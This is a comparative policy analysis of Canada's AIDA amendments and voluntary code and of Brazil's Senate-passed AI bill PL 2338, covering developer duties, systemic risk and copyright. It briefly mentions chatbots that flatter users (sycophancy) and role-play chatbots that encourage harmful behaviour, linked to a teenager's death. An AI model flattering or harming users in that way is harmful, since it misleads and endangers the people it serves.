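Todd Bailey, general counsel of the Canadian innovation group Scale AI, called the attention to general-purpose technology "a little bit misguided" because smaller models can do the same harm or worse (openparliament.ca). His objection is stronger against a compute threshold than against AIDA, which covered small systems in seven high-impact classes. It still applies to AIDA for systems outside those classes, such as a specialised program for designing proteins.

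### How much the definition covered

The four American companies testified together on 7 February, and none opposed legislation outright. They all objected that AIDA did not adjust its duties to risk. Amanda Craig of Microsoft said that a restaurant chain's inventory system would face the same requirements as facial recognition, and that businesses would need outside audits even for low-risk general-purpose systems. Perkins worried about a seafood company in his riding that was training a system to tell scallops from surf clams. He thought the system would become general-purpose if the company sold it to others.

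The bill's text does not support these examples. A clam sorter and an inventory system each have one purpose, however many customers buy them, and neither belongs to a high-impact class. At most, the bill would have required telling people that they were dealing with a machine. Craig also spoke as if "general-purpose" were the bill's term for low-risk systems, which it was not.

The companies had a stronger case about systems that really are general-purpose. Rachel Curran of Meta said, correctly, that the rules for these systems closely resembled those for high-impact systems. Even a modest office chatbot would have needed the outside assessment. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services told the committee that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars even before an audit. Curran thought the large companies could afford to comply, though they might not launch some products in Canada, and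 that the damage would fall on the Canadian industry.

Jeanette Patell of Google asked for a test of "material harm". The definition of harm had no such threshold, and Sookman pointed out that the slightest psychological harm or any economic loss to an individual would count. Only the operator's duty to stop a system and report required the harm to be serious.

Curran preferred the 2022 bill because it left the details to regulations, which would let Canada follow whatever other countries agreed. She said the amendments would restrict that freedom. Sookman, however, objected that Parliament was still leaving all the key obligations to regulations without any principles to guide them. Each was partly right, because the amendments fixed some duties in the statute, such as testing the mitigation measures, but left the content of most of the others open.

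Curran also objected to the audit and access powers, which she thought were inconsistent with the approach of the United States and the United Kingdom. Section 15 let the Commissioner test a system or model directly, but without some such power a regulator would have had to take a developer's records on trust.

The members also asked about a registry of large generative models. Foster said it would be ineffective, because the only way to know whether a model works for a given purpose is to test it for that purpose. That is true of a credit tool, but Bengio's registry had a different aim. It was meant to keep the government informed of what the most capable systems could do and how their developers were protecting them.

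### Who in the supply chain should answer

Foster welcomed the amendments' distinction between developers and deployers. Cohere, a Toronto company that trains language models and sells them to businesses, wanted downstream companies to do much more of the work. In its *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024), Cohere asked that the deployer or another downstream company assess foreseeable uses, mitigate the risks and make output identifiable (sections 7(1)(b), (c) and (g)). The model's developer would only provide appropriate support.

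Cohere argued that a model developer does not know most of the ways its customers use the model, while the customer controls the setting in which it is used and may have trained it further. The draft did place these duties on whoever first made a general-purpose system available, but it limited them to foreseeable uses. Section 8.2 gave the operator separate duties for uses that emerged later.

Cohere also cited research, including Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), which found that reducing a problem in the model does not reliably reduce it in the finished product. All three papers Cohere cited are about bias. They give a good reason to test a hiring tool as well as the model inside it, but they do not show that a customer is better placed than the laboratory to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Cohere's wording would have given that job to the customer, even one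 with no access to the training data or the parameters.

Cohere called it commercially unreasonable to expect the developer to supply free software for detecting AI output, and noted that a customer could remove a watermark without the developer seeing it happen. A label that people could recognise unaided might have met the draft's best-efforts standard without any software, but the developer would also have had to take any measures that regulations prescribed. Cohere's other requests concerned particular definitions and thresholds.

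| Section | Cohere's request | The department's reason for the clause | What the text shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(1), general-purpose system | Cover only systems that can actually serve many purposes | Stakeholders considered such systems distinct from high-impact ones | Cohere was partly right: the test was the designer's aim, so a weak system could qualify |
| 5(2) | Make a system general-purpose or high-impact, never both | Providers would often take steps to prevent high-impact uses | Both sets of duties could apply at once |
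| 8.1 | Count only material changes as creating a new system | The party in control of a change should answer for it | Cohere was right: new risks counted even if they were no greater |
| 9 | Cover only general-purpose models with systemic risk | The section dealt with harm and biased output | The section covered any machine learning model supplied for a high-impact system, however simple |
| 7 and 8.2 | Define "made available" and "manages the operations" | The amendments were to clarify duties along the chain | Cohere was right about the second phrase, which the draft left undefined |

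The reason in the first row comes from a law firm's summary, published on Mondaq, of the minister's October letter. The request about section 9 would have had the largest effect. A company that supplied a small model for screening job applicants would no longer have had to consider whether the model discriminated, leaving that duty solely to the company that built the screening system.

### Open-source developers

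Sookman argued that the amendments would apply to researchers, data scientists and open-source developers, in Canada and abroad, who might be too loosely organised for compliance to be practical. He noted that the EU was exempting free and open-source models from most obligations. Meta, which publishes the parameters of many of its models, told the committee it favoured an open approach to research but did not ask for an exemption in its opening statement.

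The draft contained no exemption for open-source work, and its effect on developers would have depended on what they published. Someone who put a complete general-purpose chatbot online in the course of international or interprovincial trade would have had all the duties in section 7, including the outside assessment, which a volunteer project could hardly have paid for. A developer who published only a general-purpose model might have escaped section 9, which covered only models for high-impact systems. Sookman's claim that AIDA would regulate machine learning models as such is therefore too broad, although the uncertainty alone might have discouraged some developers from publishing.

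### The voluntary code

AIDA's failure left a voluntary code as the main federal instrument for advanced models. Champagne announced it on 27 September 2023, the day after he appeared before INDU. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), the code took effect immediately and sets out measures that organisations "are encouraged to apply" when developing or managing general-purpose generative systems.

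The measures serve six outcomes: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness. Developers commit to assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use, to create safeguards, and to have testers attack the system to find weaknesses. If the system is for public use, they also commit to get third-party audits before release, describe the types of training data, and provide a free way to detect the system's output. Much of this reappeared two months later in section 7 of the AIDA amendments, though the code is more specific about adversarial testing and cybersecurity. Signatories also make much vaguer promises, such as to prioritise human rights and sustainability and to use AI to address global challenges (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023)).

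Ten organisations joined Canada's voluntary code in November 2024, bringing the total to 40. The Government of Canada's *Even more organizations adopting Canada’s voluntary code of conduct* (2024) lists the ten, which include the payment network Interac, the vehicle-tracking company Geotab and the charity CNIB. None of them develops frontier models. Cohere signed early, and in March 2024 it described itself as the only generative model developer to have signed both Canada's code and the White House's commitments and to have endorsed the G7's code. This suggests that few if any of the large American laboratories had signed Canada's code by then.

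The code assigns no official to check whether signatories keep their promises, and there is no penalty for breaking them. A signatory's auditor might notice a failure, but the code does not require the auditor to tell the government. The OECD's policy database (2026) still described the code as a voluntary commitment in July 2026.

Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member of INDU, had presented the code as a first stage on which AIDA would build. Bengio agreed that it was useful for getting started quickly, but called it very vague. He said that nothing guaranteed compliance, and that companies that followed it would bear costs their less careful competitors avoided. Elissa Strome, who directed Canada's AI research strategy at the research organisation CIFAR, called the code an important first step that could not be the last.

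### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute carries out and funds research on the risks of advanced AI, partly through CIFAR and the National Research Council. The government created it within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada without a statute, so it has no legal power of its own to compel a laboratory to hand over a model, its parameters or its test results, and needs the laboratory's agreement. AIDA would have given the Commissioner the power to test models, but the bill died and no federal official acquired that power.

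### Proposals since 2025

Evan Solomon became Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence in May 2025. The government's national AI strategy, published on 4 June 2026, places no duty on model developers. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, describes it as a high-level document with few timelines or details. Stan (2026), in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*, found no concrete timetable for safety regulation.

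In late July Solomon opened a consultation on the transparency of AI systems (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Human or AI bot?*). It could lead to a rule like AIDA's section 6, which required a system to identify itself as a machine, but the consultation itself is not binding. Speaking about the most advanced systems, Solomon said in September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*), and in November he voiced concerns about the frontier of AI (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*).

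Bill C-34, an online safety bill that the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would create an enforceable duty for the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly", according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The companies would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, and have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence.

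A laboratory that offers its own chatbot to the public would owe this duty. A laboratory that only sells access to a model, or publishes its parameters, would owe it only if the law counts the laboratory as a company "behind" somebody else's chatbot. AIDA's phrase about managing a system's operations left the same problem unresolved. The measures also concern what a chatbot tells its users, a much narrower subject than the foreseeable uses that section 7 would have made developers assess.

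Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AIGS Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effectiveness would depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted it to do more against sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The technology regulator was still a plan on 16 September, when Solomon said that Canada "will have" one (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*).

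## What Brazil's Senate-passed bill requires of general-purpose and generative systems

Articles 29 to 33 of PL 2338 cover general-purpose and generative systems. *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), by the Rio de Janeiro research institute ITS Rio, counts 68 duties in the bill, against 43 in the EU's AI Act. Only nine of the 68 are specific to general-purpose and generative systems, and all nine fall on developers. A laboratory would also have to meet the duties that apply to every AI developer, including copyright duties that could cost it more than the rest of the bill's requirements combined.

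### Which text to read

English copies of the bill online often reproduce the 2023 draft. Readers can quickly tell the versions apart by the Portuguese terms for the regulated companies, which are "fornecedor" and "operador" (supplier and operator) in the 2023 draft and "desenvolvedor", "distribuidor" and "aplicador" (developer, distributor and deployer) in the Senate's text.

*Complementação de Voto*, a supplement to Senator Eduardo Gomes's report as the Senate's rapporteur, set out the bill's full wording on 3 December 2024. Two days later, Gomes read his last changes to the committee (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). He deleted article 31, which gave developers of generative systems a separate duty to mitigate risks, and one criterion in article 15 for adding new high-risk uses. He also inserted article 77, on freedom of expression. The plenary adopted the result on 10 December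 with one wording change, in article 44 (Senado Federal).

The deletion did not change the neighbouring article numbers. ITS Rio used the version before the Chamber of Deputies and found the duties discussed here under the same numbers, from article 29 to article 65.

### Definitions and roles

Article 4(III) defines a general-purpose system as an AI system based on a model trained on large-scale data and able to perform a wide variety of distinct tasks. The system must also be able to serve different purposes, including ones it was not specifically developed or trained for. The bill sets no numerical threshold for "large-scale". Brazil's definition depends on what the system can do, whereas Canada's amendments used a definition based on what its designer intended. A chatbot that a company sells only as a shopping assistant could therefore qualify in Brazil if it still writes essays and computer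 code on request.

Article 4(IV) defines generative AI as a model specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. Articles 29, 30 and 32 refer to systems "de propósito geral e generativa" ("general-purpose and generative"). An amendment that Gomes accepted suggests that these articles cover systems of either kind, because it extended article 30 from general-purpose systems to generative ones as well. A company whose product is only one of the two might still argue that "and" means both. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) also uses "general-purpose or generative" when describing systemic risk in English. Zanatta and Rielli work for Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation that helped to draft the original bill and supported the Senate's version.

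A developer is a person or organisation that develops or commissions an AI system to put it on the market or use it in a service under its own name or brand, whether or not users pay. A distributor makes a system available for a third party to deploy. A deployer uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, which can include configuring it or supplying it with data. In the example of the bank in São Paulo, the laboratory and the software firm that built the credit tool are developers of different systems, and the bank is a deployer. A cloud company that resells access to the laboratory's model is probably a distributor, while one that only stores and transports data is outside the bill.

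Under article 18, a deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, counts as a developer throughout the law. Some senators wanted to exclude changes of purpose alone, but Gomes refused because a new purpose can by itself alter the level of risk.

The definition of a developer mentions only systems, so a laboratory that supplies only a model might argue that it is not a developer. The first paragraph of article 30 largely undercuts that argument, because it applies the article's requirements whether the developer supplies the system as a standalone model, inside another product, as a service, or under a free and open-source licence. An open-weight laboratory therefore has a much weaker argument for being exempt in Brazil than it would have had under the Canadian draft. That paragraph covers only article 30, but it would be odd to read article 29 more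 narrowly, since the assessment under article 29 determines whether article 30 applies.

### The preliminary assessment

For most systems, the preliminary assessment is optional. Under Article 12, a developer, distributor or deployer "poderá" (may) classify the risk of its system before release or use. Doing so counts as good practice, and an authority can consider it when setting a penalty. Gomes told the committee that the assessment had gone from mandatory to good practice out of respect for economic freedom.

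ITS Rio nevertheless listed article 12 as a duty, although the article says "poderá" ("may"). CGI.br, the committee that steers internet policy in Brazil, quoted the same word in a March 2026 technical note and called the choice contradictory. The bill's heavier duties depend on the level of risk, but companies do not have to determine that level. CGI.br proposed changing "may" to "must", with a simpler procedure for small companies and low-impact systems.

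Article 29 makes the preliminary assessment mandatory ("deverá", must) for developers of general-purpose and generative systems, who must also have the relevant documentation on the system's development. The assessment must identify the expected levels of risk, including potential systemic risk. It must consider the purposes for which people can reasonably be expected to use the system, as well as the bill's criteria for high risk. (The 3 December text cites the wrong section for those criteria, which are in chapter III.) Article 29 gives no deadline, but article 4(XV) defines a preliminary assessment as one that takes place before use or release.

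A "reasonably expected" purpose is probably narrower than the "reasonably foreseeable" use in Canada's amendments. A laboratory can foresee that some customers will use its system for fraud and still argue that fraud is not a purpose it expects. Article 30 of the bill refers to foreseeable risks, but it applies only to developers whose systems pose systemic risk.

Under article 4(XV), the assessment is a simplified self-assessment, so the developer needs no outside assessor. CGI.br thought it could be a short stage of development in which a company compares its system with the legal lists. The developer of a general-purpose system does not have to send the result to anyone unless asked, but under article 12 a sectoral authority, such as the health or telecommunications regulator, can demand to see the assessment.

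### Systemic risk

Everything in article 30 depends on a finding of systemic risk, which article 4(XXX) defines as potential adverse effects of a general-purpose or generative system that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025), a presentation to the Chamber's committee, quotes the same definition, so it had not changed by July 2025.

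The European Commission uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Brazil's definition does not require large scale or an advanced model, and it sets no compute threshold or minimum number of users. A small image generator could meet the definition if schoolchildren used it to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The definition also does not explain what makes an impact "significant", and the developer of a frontier model with careful safeguards might conclude that no significant impact on rights was likely.

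The developer makes this judgment first, and it has a reason to answer no because a positive answer brings seven more requirements. The main check is article 12, which lets the competent authority reclassify an AI system after notifying the company and hearing its defence. The bill assigns that role to the ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency. The power to reclassify appears in a chapter that otherwise deals with prohibited and high-risk uses, so a developer could argue that it does not cover systemic risk, but the wording is general enough for the ANPD to disagree.

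### The seven requirements where there is systemic risk

A developer must meet the requirements of article 30 before it makes the system available or puts it on the market "for commercial purposes". ITS Rio listed these requirements for generative AI without mentioning systemic risk, but the bill's text clearly limits them to systems with systemic risk. Gomes also relied on this limit when he rejected amendments to confine the duties to high-risk systems.

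Item I requires a description of the general-purpose model. The bill does not specify what the description must contain, so the developer can decide how long to make it.

Item II requires the developer to document the tests and analyses it carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, "as appropriate and technically feasible". The developer chooses the tests, and no result prevents release. A developer that ran no tests would have trouble showing that it had met item II, but one that ran a few easy tests might be able to. The item only indirectly requires the developer to reduce the risks that the tests reveal.

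Under item III, the developer must document the risks that it could not mitigate and that remain after development. This could be the most informative document in the file, but also the most awkward for the developer in a later lawsuit, which may encourage vague drafting. Article 30 does not require the developer to publish it or give it to customers.

Item IV allows developers to train only on datasets that were lawfully collected and processed, and requires adequate data governance, especially for personal data. It refers to both Brazil's general data protection law and the bill's own chapter on copyright. A laboratory that owes Brazilian authors money for its training data may therefore breach article 30 as well as the copyright articles.

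Item V requires the developer to publish a summary of the training dataset, in line with future regulations. ITS Rio described this as a duty to publish the dataset itself, which would be far more demanding and, for most commercial laboratories, impossible without infringing other people's rights. Item VI requires the developer to apply the relevant standards when designing the system, to reduce energy use, resource use and waste and to increase efficiency. It sets no limit on the energy a training run may use.

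Item VII requires technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use, with the stated purpose of letting other developers, distributors and deployers understand how the system works. This is a considerable improvement for the software firm with the credit tool, which the Canadian draft entitled only to a plain-language description.

The phrase about commercial purposes is hard to reconcile with the paragraph that extends article 30 to free and open-source licences. The article probably does not cover a university that publishes a model for other researchers. It probably does cover a company that gives away its model's parameters and earns money from related services, though the company could argue that the release itself was not commercial.

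Developers can also draw up or join codes of good practice to demonstrate compliance, and under article 33 the ANPD approves such codes for general-purpose systems. Since most of the seven items are open-ended, a code might define what they mean in practice.

### Cooperation with companies downstream

Article 32 applies to developers that offer a general-purpose or generative system as a resource for other people's services, for example through an API. For as long as they provide and support the service, they must cooperate with the other developers, distributors and deployers in the chain ("demais agentes de IA") so that those companies can mitigate risks and respect the rights that the bill gives to affected people. ITS Rio summarised this as cooperation with the authorities, which does not match the article's wording.

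This duty does not depend on systemic risk. A developer that has found none must still help a customer whose credit tool treats applicants unfairly because of a fault in the model. The bill is less clear about how much help the developer owes. It requires the developer to cooperate "to the extent of its participation", a phrase Gomes added late, and the article does not list what a customer may ask for.

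Articles 12, 18 and 25 let companies in the chain request the information they need for a preliminary assessment or an impact assessment, and they require technical access and assistance where a system is high-risk. All three protect trade secrets. A laboratory could probably withhold its training data, but it would probably still have to share the results of its bias tests.

Article 32 may require very little for an open-weight model. If a laboratory publishes the parameters and provides no further service, there is no obvious support period during which it would have to cooperate.

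### Synthetic content, misuse and incidents

Some duties outside articles 29 to 33 also matter to a general-purpose developer. Article 19 requires systems that generate synthetic content, including images, video, audio and text, to put an identifier in that content so that people can check its authenticity or trace its origin and later changes. The identifier does not have to be visible, and artists can put the notice in a work's credits or metadata if there is no risk of spreading false information. Regulations would set the technical details, and the ANPD would have to offer a library of software for this purpose.

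The marking duty takes account of the state of the art. This matters most for text, because people can remove the marks from a paragraph by rewriting it, while a watermark in an image can survive some editing.

Article 19 is better read as applying to all AI systems that generate synthetic content, whether or not they are high-risk. Its wording has no high-risk limit, whereas article 21, in the same section, expressly names high-risk systems. Zanatta and Rielli also described it as a rule for systems that generate synthetic content, without that limit. Few image generators or chatbots would be high-risk, so the article would have very little effect if it covered only high-risk systems. A laboratory might still claim that it does not apply to an ordinary chatbot, because it is in the bill's section on high-risk systems and ITS Rio classed it as a high-risk duty.

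Article 13 prohibits AI systems for certain purposes, including producing child sexual abuse material and inducing people to behave in ways that damage their health or safety. Zanatta and Rielli gave the example of language models that play fictional characters and encourage harmful behaviour, and mentioned a 14-year-old in the United States who died after compulsive use of such a chatbot. The article's first paragraph requires every developer, including one that has found no systemic risk, to take measures against the use of its systems for these purposes. It sets no standard for how effective the measures must be.

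Article 42 requires developers, distributors and deployers of any AI system to report serious incidents to the sectoral authority, such as those that endanger life, interrupt critical infrastructure or seriously violate fundamental rights. The authority checks how serious the incident is and can order measures to reverse or mitigate its effects. Canada's amendments would have required the operator to stop the system without waiting for an order, a step that article 42 leaves to the authority.

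No report is due until the sectoral authority has set a deadline and defined what counts as serious. A general chatbot may have no sectoral authority. Its reports would presumably go to the ANPD, which Article 47 makes the regulator for activities that no other body supervises.

Under a further reporting duty in article 25, a company that discovers unexpected and significant risks after release must immediately inform the authority and the rest of the chain. Because this provision belongs to the rules on impact assessments for high-risk systems, it may not apply to the developer of a general chatbot.

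### The power to simplify or waive

Article 33 lets the ANPD, together with the other regulators, decide when the duties on general-purpose and generative systems "will be simplified or waived". It must base the decision on the risk involved and the state of the art. Campos Thomaz's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's one-page chart of the Senate version, also notes this power.

Article 33 covers everything in articles 29 to 32, so the ANPD could use it to excuse a class of small models even from the preliminary assessment. The ANPD could not use it to excuse anyone from marking synthetic content, reporting incidents or paying authors, because those duties are elsewhere in the bill. Two other provisions could reduce the duties of particular groups. Article 67 calls for different criteria for small companies and startups. Another clause, which CGI.br cited as article 73, provides for simplified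 regimes, for example for research. In the 3 December text, this clause was in article 1 and also covered open and free formats that are not high-risk.

The bill has no counterpart to article 33 that would let the ANPD add requirements for the most capable models, as Canada's cabinet could have done by regulation. Article 46 would let the ANPD issue general rules on AI, but a rule imposing new tests on frontier developers would be open to challenge, because article 30 contains a closed list and mentions regulations only for the training-data summary. If the ANPD wanted to treat these developers more strictly, it would be safer to demand more detail under the seven existing items.

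### Who owes an algorithmic impact assessment

The algorithmic impact assessment, which is longer than the preliminary assessment, analyses a system's effects on fundamental rights and sets out measures to prevent, mitigate or reverse the harmful ones. Summaries of the bill differ on whether it is required for every general-purpose system, only those with systemic risk, or only high-risk systems.

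Under Article 25, a developer or deployer that puts a system on the market must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment whenever the system or its use is high-risk. Articles 29 to 33, which cover general-purpose and generative systems, do not mention this assessment. Being general-purpose therefore does not by itself make a system subject to the requirement, and neither does a finding of systemic risk. ITS Rio also ties the duty to high-risk systems, as do Zanatta and Rielli.

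The one exception is article 12, which lets the competent authority order an impact assessment if it gives reasons and hears the company first. The article does not confine such orders to systems already classed as high-risk, so a general-purpose developer could receive one.

The bill is less clear about general-purpose systems that people are likely to use for a high-risk purpose. Article 14 treats a system as high-risk when somebody *employs* it for one of twelve types of purpose, such as recruitment, medical diagnosis or access to essential services. (Credit is not listed by name, so the bank's tool would be high-risk only if a loan counts as an essential service.) A laboratory that advertises its chatbot for screening job applicants has probably put a high-risk system on the market. A laboratory that only expects some customers to use its chatbot this way could reply that the customers,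 not the laboratory, employ it for recruitment. The wording supports that reply, and article 25 also requires the authorities to consider each company's role in the chain.

### Copyright duties on training

The copyright articles apply to all AI developers, whatever the risk of their systems. They define development to include data mining, training, retraining, testing, validation and application. A developer can therefore owe money for training on a novel even if the finished model never reproduces any of its text.

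The first duty, under article 62, is for a developer that uses protected content to publish a summary of it on an easily accessible website. Trade secret protection limits what the summary must include, and regulations would set its form. Listing individual works would hardly be practical for a training set of trillions of tokens, which contains text from a vast number of web pages, most of them protected by copyright. A summary by source or collection would be easier to produce, but a novelist could not tell from an entry for "books" whether the developer had used hers.

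The second is to respect objections. Article 64 lets rights holders prohibit the use of their works in AI development. It does not specify how they must object, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. It also does not require a laboratory to retrain a model when an objection arrives too late, but the laboratory can still be liable for damages.

Third, Article 65 requires anyone in the chain who uses protected content for mining, training or development to pay the rights holders. This can include a software firm that fine-tunes a laboratory's model on a newspaper archive. Rights holders can negotiate directly or through a collective body, and may choose to charge nothing. The article sets no rate, but the calculation must be reasonable and proportionate, and must take into account the company's size and how far the system's output competes with the original works.

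Rights holders are entitled to payment only if they live in Brazil or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. An American journalist whose articles are in the training data would have no claim under article 65 unless American law offered Brazilian journalists something similar. The journalist might still be able to object under article 64, which has no such condition.

Article 63 exempts text and data mining by research bodies, museums, archives, libraries and educational institutions. They must have had lawful access to the works, have no commercial purpose and not harm the owners' economic interests. An institution cannot use the exemption if a company that sells AI systems controls or partly owns it, so a laboratory could not avoid payment by assembling its dataset through a non-profit subsidiary.

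Disputes are likely over when the obligations in articles 62 to 65 begin. The bill has a general exemption for research and development before market release, although existing copyright law still applies to that work. A laboratory could therefore argue that it has no obligations under these articles until it releases the model. Even if that were correct, it would need to have recorded its sources during training.

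### One language model on release day

Suppose a laboratory releases a large language model in Brazil as a public chatbot and through an API. The model accepts text and writes text and code. Suppose also that the bill has become law in its Senate form, that it applies to the laboratory, and that the regulations are in place.

The laboratory starts with the preliminary assessment, listing the uses it expects: programming, customer service, help with homework, questions about health, and personnel work. It compares each with the high-risk uses in article 14. These include deciding which pupils a school admits, but not helping a pupil with an essay. Helping a doctor with a diagnosis can also be high-risk, though answering a general question about headaches probably is not. The laboratory concludes that the chatbot is not high-risk because it does not offer it for any purpose listed in article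 14. It does find systemic risk, because very many people will type private information into the chatbot and rely on its answers.

The laboratory then completes the documents for article 30. Its test records might show that it gave the model pairs of identical CVs with different names and tried to extract personal data from it. Suppose the model revealed a real telephone number in 40 of 10,000 attempts before mitigation and in 5 of 10,000 afterwards. The tests and the improvement go into the file under item II, and the remaining 5 in 10,000 under item III. The laboratory may still release the model because article 30 sets no maximum rate for such disclosures, though data protection law might not allow it.

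Some entries in the table are documents the bill expressly requires, and the others are evidence the laboratory would need if an authority asked whether it had complied.

| On file on release day | Article | Status | Needed without systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation on the system's development | 29 | Required document | Yes |
| Preliminary assessment | 29 | Required document | Yes |
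| Description of the model | 30(I) | Required document | No |
| Records of tests and risk analyses | 30(II) | Required document | No |
| List of risks that remain | 30(III) | Required document | No |
| Proof that the data is lawful and well governed | 30(IV) | Evidence | No, though other data law still applies |
| Summary of the training dataset | 30(V) | Required document, public | No |
| Measures on energy, resources and waste | 30(VI) | Evidence | No |
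| Technical documentation and instructions for use | 30(VII) | Required document, for companies downstream | No |
| Summary of protected works | 62 | Required document, public | Yes |
| Objections, licences and payments to rights holders | 64, 65 | Evidence | Yes |
| Method for identifying synthetic content | 19 | Evidence | Yes |
| Measures against prohibited uses | 13 | Evidence | Yes |

If the laboratory had found no systemic risk, it could have left out the description of the model, the test records and the list of remaining risks, the documents from which a regulator would learn the most about the model. It would still have had to publish a summary of the protected works and pay for them.

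The laboratory's file contains no licence. It also contains no report from an outside assessor, unlike a file under Canada's amendments. Article 34 of the Brazilian bill lets authorities accredit bodies to assess compliance, but does not itself require the laboratory to hire one. The file includes an algorithmic impact assessment only if the ANPD has ordered one. The laboratory does not send any of the file to the ANPD on release day.

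A month later, a firm in Recife buys access through the API and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk purpose and the firm is the tool's developer, so it must complete an impact assessment before selling it. For the assessment, the firm needs to know how the model treated the pairs of CVs. The instructions for use might not include those results, but the firm can ask for them under articles 25 and 32. If the laboratory refused, it would have to explain why the results are a trade secret.

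By then the laboratory may have replaced the model with a new version. Articles 29 and 30 have no rule on when an updated system counts as a new one. Article 18's rule on substantial changes covers deployers and distributors, since a developer is already responsible for its system. A laboratory that updates its model every few weeks could therefore argue that one preliminary assessment covers a long series of versions, at least while the expected uses and the level of risk stay the same.

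## How Brazil's Congress changed the general-purpose rules

Pacheco's original bill had one sentence on general-purpose systems. By June 2024 Eduardo Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur, had replaced it with seven requirements for every developer of a general-purpose model. By December most of the requirements applied only where there was systemic risk, and Gomes had deleted a separate duty on developers of generative systems. The Chamber of Deputies had not voted on the amended bill as of November 2026.

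### One sentence in 2023

A committee of jurists wrote most of the original bill and delivered its draft in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That timing helps explain why the bill had little on general-purpose systems and did not define them.

Article 13 required the provider of any AI system to classify its risk before release. Its first paragraph required providers of general-purpose systems to include "the intended purposes or applications" in that classification (English translation, Pacheco's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*, 2023). The paragraph referred to article 17's list of high-risk uses, so the provider had to consider whether its system was intended for any of them. A laboratory that intended its chatbot for conversation and drafting could say so and would have had no further duty specific to general-purpose systems.

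The authority could reclassify the system. If it found a high risk, the provider had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment and could be penalized if its preliminary assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untruthful.

### Seven requirements for every model

The Senate set up a temporary committee on AI in August 2023, and Gomes published a preliminary substitute on 24 April 2024. KLA Advogados' *Senate Commission Presents Substitute For Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes a text that drew on ten other bills and relied on companies to assess risk themselves. The summary mentions copyright duties but no rules specific to general-purpose systems. Comments were due by 9 May. ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) said this left too little time for a full analysis, and it covered only a few points.

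Gomes's first full report was much more demanding. It deals with only six amendments to PL 2338, so it probably predates the version of 18 June, by which time senators had filed dozens. Article 32 of the substitute in Gomes's *Parecer* (2024) required the developer of a general-purpose model to do the following before putting it on the market or into service:

- show, through tests and analyses, that it had identified, reduced and mitigated reasonably foreseeable risks, with the involvement of independent experts
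- document the risks it could not mitigate, and the model's environmental and social impacts
- use only lawfully collected and processed data, with adequate governance
- design the system for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity
- apply the relevant standards to reduce energy use, resource use and waste
- write technical documentation and intelligible instructions for later developers
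- set up a quality management system to ensure and document compliance

Most of this is a close translation of article 28b in the European Parliament's June 2023 amendments to the EU's AI Act, which covered "foundation models". The European text listed health and safety among the risks to mitigate. Gomes left out both and listed fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, the democratic process, and the spread of disinformation and of speech promoting hatred or violence.

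The fourth requirement had no equivalent in the version the Senate passed. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a model produces a given output. In AI research, corrigibility means that people can correct a system or switch it off without it resisting. The report defined neither term, and "appropriate levels" would have left a regulator much to decide, but a developer would still have had to measure these properties by a suitable method, such as evaluations involving outside experts.

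The article also named the developer of a model, whereas article 30 of the Senate-passed text refers to systems. A laboratory that supplied only a model would therefore have found it harder to argue that it was exempt.

Other provisions of the first report were stricter than those that replaced them. Every developer had to carry out a preliminary assessment, keep it for five years and share it with the authority as regulations required. Developers of general-purpose and generative models had to keep their technical documentation available to the authority for ten years. The authority could simplify the general-purpose duties but had no express power to waive them. The report also excluded general-purpose systems from the simplified rules it planned for free and open formats, whereas the December text excludes only high-risk systems.

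### The changes of June and July 2024

On 4 July Gomes read the committee a list of fifteen changes to his 18 June report. According to the meeting's record, Senado Federal's *20ª* (2024), two of them concerned general-purpose developers. The developers would have to keep their technical documentation available for five years instead of ten, and write their instructions for everyone in the chain, including distributors.

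Senators Carlos Viana, who chaired the committee, and Laércio Oliveira proposed amendments to the general-purpose requirements. Gomes rejected their amendments, along with several others on governance. He argued that risk-based regulation needs some public scrutiny and minimum guarantees.

Gomes also shortened the list of high-risk uses, which general-purpose developers must consult for their preliminary assessments. The 2023 bill had listed credit rating as a high-risk use. In May, the consumer institute Idec (2024) objected that the April text omitted it. In his first report, Gomes agreed that assessing people's capacity for debt should remain high-risk, but he left it off the list in the same document. The July changes confirmed the exclusion, so the Senate-passed list does not name credit.

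The committee did not vote that month. Brasil de Fato blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, along with resistance from the right.

| Date | Preliminary assessment | Other duties specific to general-purpose or generative developers | Role of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2023, original bill | Mandatory for every system; general-purpose providers must include intended purposes | None | Mentioned only in a general principle |
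| 24 April 2024, preliminary text | Self-assessment that determines a system's duties | KLA Advogados mentions none | KLA Advogados mentions none |
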